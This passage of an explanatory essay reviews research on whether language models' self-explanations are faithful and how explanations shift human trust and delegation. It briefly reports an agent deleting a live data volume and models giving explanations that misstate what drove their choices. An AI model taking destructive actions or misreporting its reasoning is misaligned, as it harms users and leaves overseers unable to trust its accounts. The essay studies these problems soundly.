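A wrong counterfactual can lead to a bad decision. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Mayne imagines a doctor who prescribes drugs to lower a patient's blood pressure slightly, based on the model's claim that this would change its prediction. If the claim is false, the model will still predict high risk afterwards, and a truer explanation might have pointed to a different treatment. Even a valid counterfactual would show only how the model's prediction changes, not whether the drug helps the patient.

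### Explanations that help predict a model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026). They started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas.

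In each pair, the model answered the first question and explained its answer. The second question differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Another model, acting as the observer, saw the first question and answer and predicted how the tested model would answer the second question. The observer did this once without the explanation and once with it, and the researchers averaged the results over five observers. Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

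NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 75% to 82%, the NSG is 0.07/0.25, or 28%. An NSG of 100% means the explanations make every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they lower the observer's accuracy.

All 18 models' explanations helped, with NSGs between 11% and 37%. The gain varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors occurred because models do not always give the same answer twice, but this was not the main cause. Even with this randomness, a perfect observer could have reached an NSG of 78% for one model that scored 36%.

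For 5% to 15% of the question pairs, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The first explanation sounds principled, but anyone relying on it would have wrongly predicted that the car would stay on course.

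An explanation might help an observer even if the model has no special knowledge of itself. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Its own explanations | Another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
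| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, by about 2 to 4 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the small remaining advantage may not come from introspection. A model that believes cholesterol is very important will tend to mention it in explanations and rely on it in predictions, even if it doesn't observe how it reached any particular answer.

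### Reconciling the two results

In the 2025 paper, a model had to name the exact point at which its own prediction would change, while in the 2026 paper its explanation only had to help someone else predict its answers in similar cases on average. An explanation can fail the first test and pass the second. Suppose a model predicts high risk for any blood pressure above 110, but says it would predict low risk at 120. This counterfactual is invalid because the model would still predict high risk at 120. Yet an observer who believes it learns that blood pressure matters, and will correctly predict the model's answer for otherwise identical patients, except those with pressures between 111 and 120. Without the explanation, the observer might have thought that the patient's age was decisive.

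Both results can therefore be true of the same model, though neither paper ran both tests on the same models. A model's explanation is often a useful rough guide to what influences its choices, but its claims about exactly what would have changed a choice are unreliable.

It is less clear how far this applies to an agent explaining a disaster. Both papers used short yes-or-no questions, and in the 2026 study some explanations came before the answers. No one accused the models of wrongdoing. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether explanations are as faithful when a model has a reason to misreport its motives.

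Researchers could test the PocketOS agent's explanation. If the agent deleted the volume because it assumed that only staging would be affected, it should not delete the volume when it knows that the volume holds live data. Researchers could rebuild the situation on an isolated copy of the system and run the agent from just before the deletion, 100 times with the volume unlabelled and 100 times with it clearly labelled as live. If the agent deleted the volume 20 times without the label and once with it, its explanation would be credible. If it deleted the volume 20 times in each condition, the assumption probably did not lead to the deletion. The unlabelled runs would also give an estimate of how often the agent makes this mistake.

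## How explanations change people's trust in a model's decisions

The PocketOS agent wrote a largely correct account of its own bad decision. Someone who read only that account might trust the agent with the next job. The worry is that people judge an explanation by its fluency and apparent insight, infer that the model is competent, and then let it make decisions they cannot check.

Researchers have often tested whether explanations make people accept a model's answers, and have some evidence about what people look for in an explanation. They have also found that people delegate more to an AI they believe is accurate. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether a model's good analysis of past events makes people let it make future decisions.

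### When people cannot check the answer

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that, with older kinds of AI system, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite that result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* and test several kinds of explanation that language models now give.

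The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems they were given. Each person saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam and judged whether each of DeepSeek-R1's answers was right. The model had answered half of each person's problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

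Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw one addition, which was the model's reasoning trace (the working it writes before it answers), a summary of that trace, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

With the supporting explanation, people accepted 66.0% of answers, compared with 57.3% when they saw only the answer. To see whether this did any harm, one has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues report false trust, which is the share of the answers a person accepts that are in fact wrong. Because half of all the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from it:

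wrong answers accepted = (all answers accepted × false trust) / 0.5

For the supporting explanation, this gives 0.660 × 0.439 / 0.5, or 58%.

| What people saw with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
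| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

These figures don't support the paper's abstract, which calls reasoning traces and supporting explanations "persuasive but not informative". The supporting explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 3.8. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that those participants lacked the knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones, but that would mean the explanations gave the other groups useful information.

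The abstract also describes arguments on both sides as the only format that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The group that saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the gap between its acceptance of right and wrong answers was 20.8 points, compared with 21.0 for the group that saw the trace.

With the supporting explanation, people accepted more wrong answers, yet false trust fell. This can happen when acceptance of right answers rises by more. False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stayed the same but the AI was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 8% with the supporting explanation and 9% with no explanation.

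All these differences are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so acceptance of them would have to differ by about 14 points to be distinguishable from chance. No group differed from the first by more than 7.3 points. The rise in overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0% could also be due to chance. The study is weak evidence that people accept more answers when a model argues for them, and it does not show that explanations increase false trust. It also tested exam answers rather than decisions.

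*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong answers. Each of its 308 participants answered eight factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was again right half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three sources. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

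| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7, averaged over responses with and without sources. Yet false trust was again highest when people saw only the answer. People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the study used hard questions, each of which fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Explanations might do less harm or less good on questions where people can rely more on their own knowledge.

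### What people judge an explanation by

Longer explanations make people more confident in an answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In one set of experiments, the model gave a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words), or just a statement of how sure it was. People's confidence rose with length, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right answer as more probable about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with only the statement. Guessing would give 50%.

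The models contained better information than their explanations conveyed. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, people's estimates would have favoured the right answer about 59% to 60% of the time, while the probabilities extracted from the models would have done so about 75% to 78% of the time.

When there were no sources, people also rated how well Theta justified its answers almost the same whether it was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). They did notice some contradictions, however. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with those three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other nine. In a follow-up with 604 people, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects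 What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a short video presenting language models as machines made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

The participants in Palod and colleagues' study also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning traces, which the answering model had produced itself. This feeling of understanding was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct.

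Experts can rely on superficial features too. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI teammates. An explanation that showed a good understanding of the question, as rated by a language model, was a fairly good sign that the answer was right, but players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation included quotations. One useful feature, whether the explanation referred to specific evidence in the question, also influenced players.

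Experience with AI may help people judge explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that, among people who saw text explanations, those with no AI experience trusted the AI's suggestion 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience trusted it 51.1% of the time when it was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. The experienced group was better at resisting bad suggestions but also missed more good ones.

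None of these results isolates the effect of fluency, because a longer explanation usually contains more information as well as more fluent text. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent language makes clinicians more likely to follow bad advice, but found no study that tested this directly.

### When explanations help professionals

Explanations have improved professional judgment in at least one setting. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

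Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. Part of the 7.2-point difference probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. In an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this analysis left out some of the cases where AI advice had made the most difference.

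The reasoning did not make radiologists more likely to follow bad advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with little or no explanation. By contrast, the students judging exam answers accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' data do not support the idea that explanations help people who know enough to check them, as radiologists can by looking at the scan. Students who said they immediately knew an answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% to 79% of the time with one, depending on the kind. Few participants were that confident, so these figures are very uncertain.

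Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment on a task closer to a decision than a diagnosis, which can later be shown to be right or wrong. In the experiment, 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition at MIT. Some worked alone, some saw a model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw its reasons. The reasons made the recommendations more persuasive without making the evaluators' decisions more accurate. But accuracy meant agreement with four human experts, who could not know which entries would have succeeded.

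### From accepting answers to handing over decisions

Delegating to a model requires more trust than accepting its answer, because people let it act before they know what it will do. The quiz study measured delegation and acceptance separately. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute it to prevent this. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

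In the other part, the players gave their own answer first. They then saw the suggestions and explanations of two AI teammates, including any they had muted, and chose a final answer. This let them use an AI's knowledge without letting it act alone. An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. Gor and colleagues did not test whether better explanations made teams less likely to mute an AI.

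Other studies support parts of the link between explanations and delegation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were more likely to hand tasks to it. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could make predictions themselves or delegate them to an AI. Experts who were first given an explanation of the AI's general method judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. However, the explanation covered how the AI made predictions, not why past events had happened.

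Robots that explain their own failures are doing something closer to post-hoc analysis. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed on purpose three times, for example by not gripping a piece. Some robots carried on as if nothing had happened. Others apologised and said that something might have gone wrong. A third group apologised, named the fault and, where possible, corrected it. People rated both kinds of apologetic robot as more trustworthy and intelligent than robots that carried on, so the benefit did not depend on a correct diagnosis.

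In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own mistake kept its credibility because people took the admission as a sign of honesty. Such effects may not last, as *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies and explanations restore less confidence in a robot's ability as its failures add up.

Neither the puzzle study nor the chatbot study appears to have tested whether people would let the machine make a consequential decision for them. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes the same limitation in research on delegation to chatbots, most of which measures what people intend to do or say they do, not what they actually delegate. The claim that a good post-mortem leads people to delegate future decisions is therefore an extrapolation. It is plausible because explanations can raise confidence in a model's answers and confidence predicts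 delegation, but those findings come from different people doing different tasks.

To test this directly, researchers would give two groups of people the same facts about a model's past decisions and give only one group the model's analysis of them. Everyone would then choose which new decisions to make themselves and which to leave to the model. Researchers would also need to measure the regret of the decisions people left to the model, because delegating more does harm only if the model chooses worse than the person would have.

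### Remedies for readers

Accurate sources have the best experimental support of the remedies aimed at readers. In Kim and colleagues' study, adding links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and slightly raised agreement with right ones. The effect might have been larger if more people had used the links, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none of the links they were given, though the people who clicked may have been more careful in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on a different task, in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

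Sources can also make a wrong answer look well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

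When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, the passages seemed to make a large difference to whether physicians kept their own answer. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no passage supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Theta's links led to whole web pages, which often contained the correct information. A short passage that a system cites for its own answer may be less likely to expose a mistake.

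More detailed evidence can lower people's trust in a model without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that matches each claim in a model's answer to evidence in the original papers and marks the claims that have none. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on the model just as much when editing text it had written. Checking every claim was hard work, and their time was limited.

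Much weaker evidence supports showing people arguments for and against a model's answer. In Palod and colleagues' study, the group that saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers, but that could be chance. The quality of the counterarguments may also matter. In one example, the model's answer to a calculus problem was correct, and the argument against it only listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. A similar list could accompany almost any answer. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses also had alternatives to consider, but they followed GPT-4's first choice 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 25% to 31% of the time. The lists and the single diagnoses were wrong on different cases, and on only a handful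 of each, so the cases may explain some of the difference.

Stating uncertainty can help people judge whether a model is right without improving their own choices. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence, so that it said "I am not sure" when it gave its answer a low probability. To do this, they kept only the responses where the two matched. People judged more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them could not answer the questions without help. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that advice is doubtful is more useful to someone who can wait, ask an expert or run a test.

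The stated confidence also has to be accurate. When quiz teams chose between answers by comparing confidence scores from different AI systems, they were right only 52.3% of the time. A score of 90% did not mean the same thing in every system.

A record of past decisions gives people evidence that doesn't depend on how well the model writes. The quiz teams started with no information about their AI teammates and learned from watching them play. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them active throughout. When AI teammates disagreed, the share of times the teams chose the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% as the rounds went on. Gor and colleagues recommend showing users where an AI has succeeded and failed as they work with it. But they did not compare teams that saw a record with teams that did not, and the players may have improved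 with practice.

A short record of correct suggestions can mislead people about a model's reliability. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so it is unclear how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

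The earlier file-conversion example shows how long a record of results needs to be. Suppose one agent always picks tool A (90% reliable) and another always picks tool B (60%).

| Runs by each agent | Better agent has more successes | Equal | Worse agent has more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 6% |
| 5 | 79% | 16% | 6% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | Less than 1% |

Few important decisions come in sets of 20 similar cases. People also tend to read too much into a few results. For example, Baron and Hershey's students became more willing to let a partner bet for them when the partner had been lucky. A more useful record would also list the options the agent had, what it knew about them and which one it chose, so that people could judge its decisions as well as their results.
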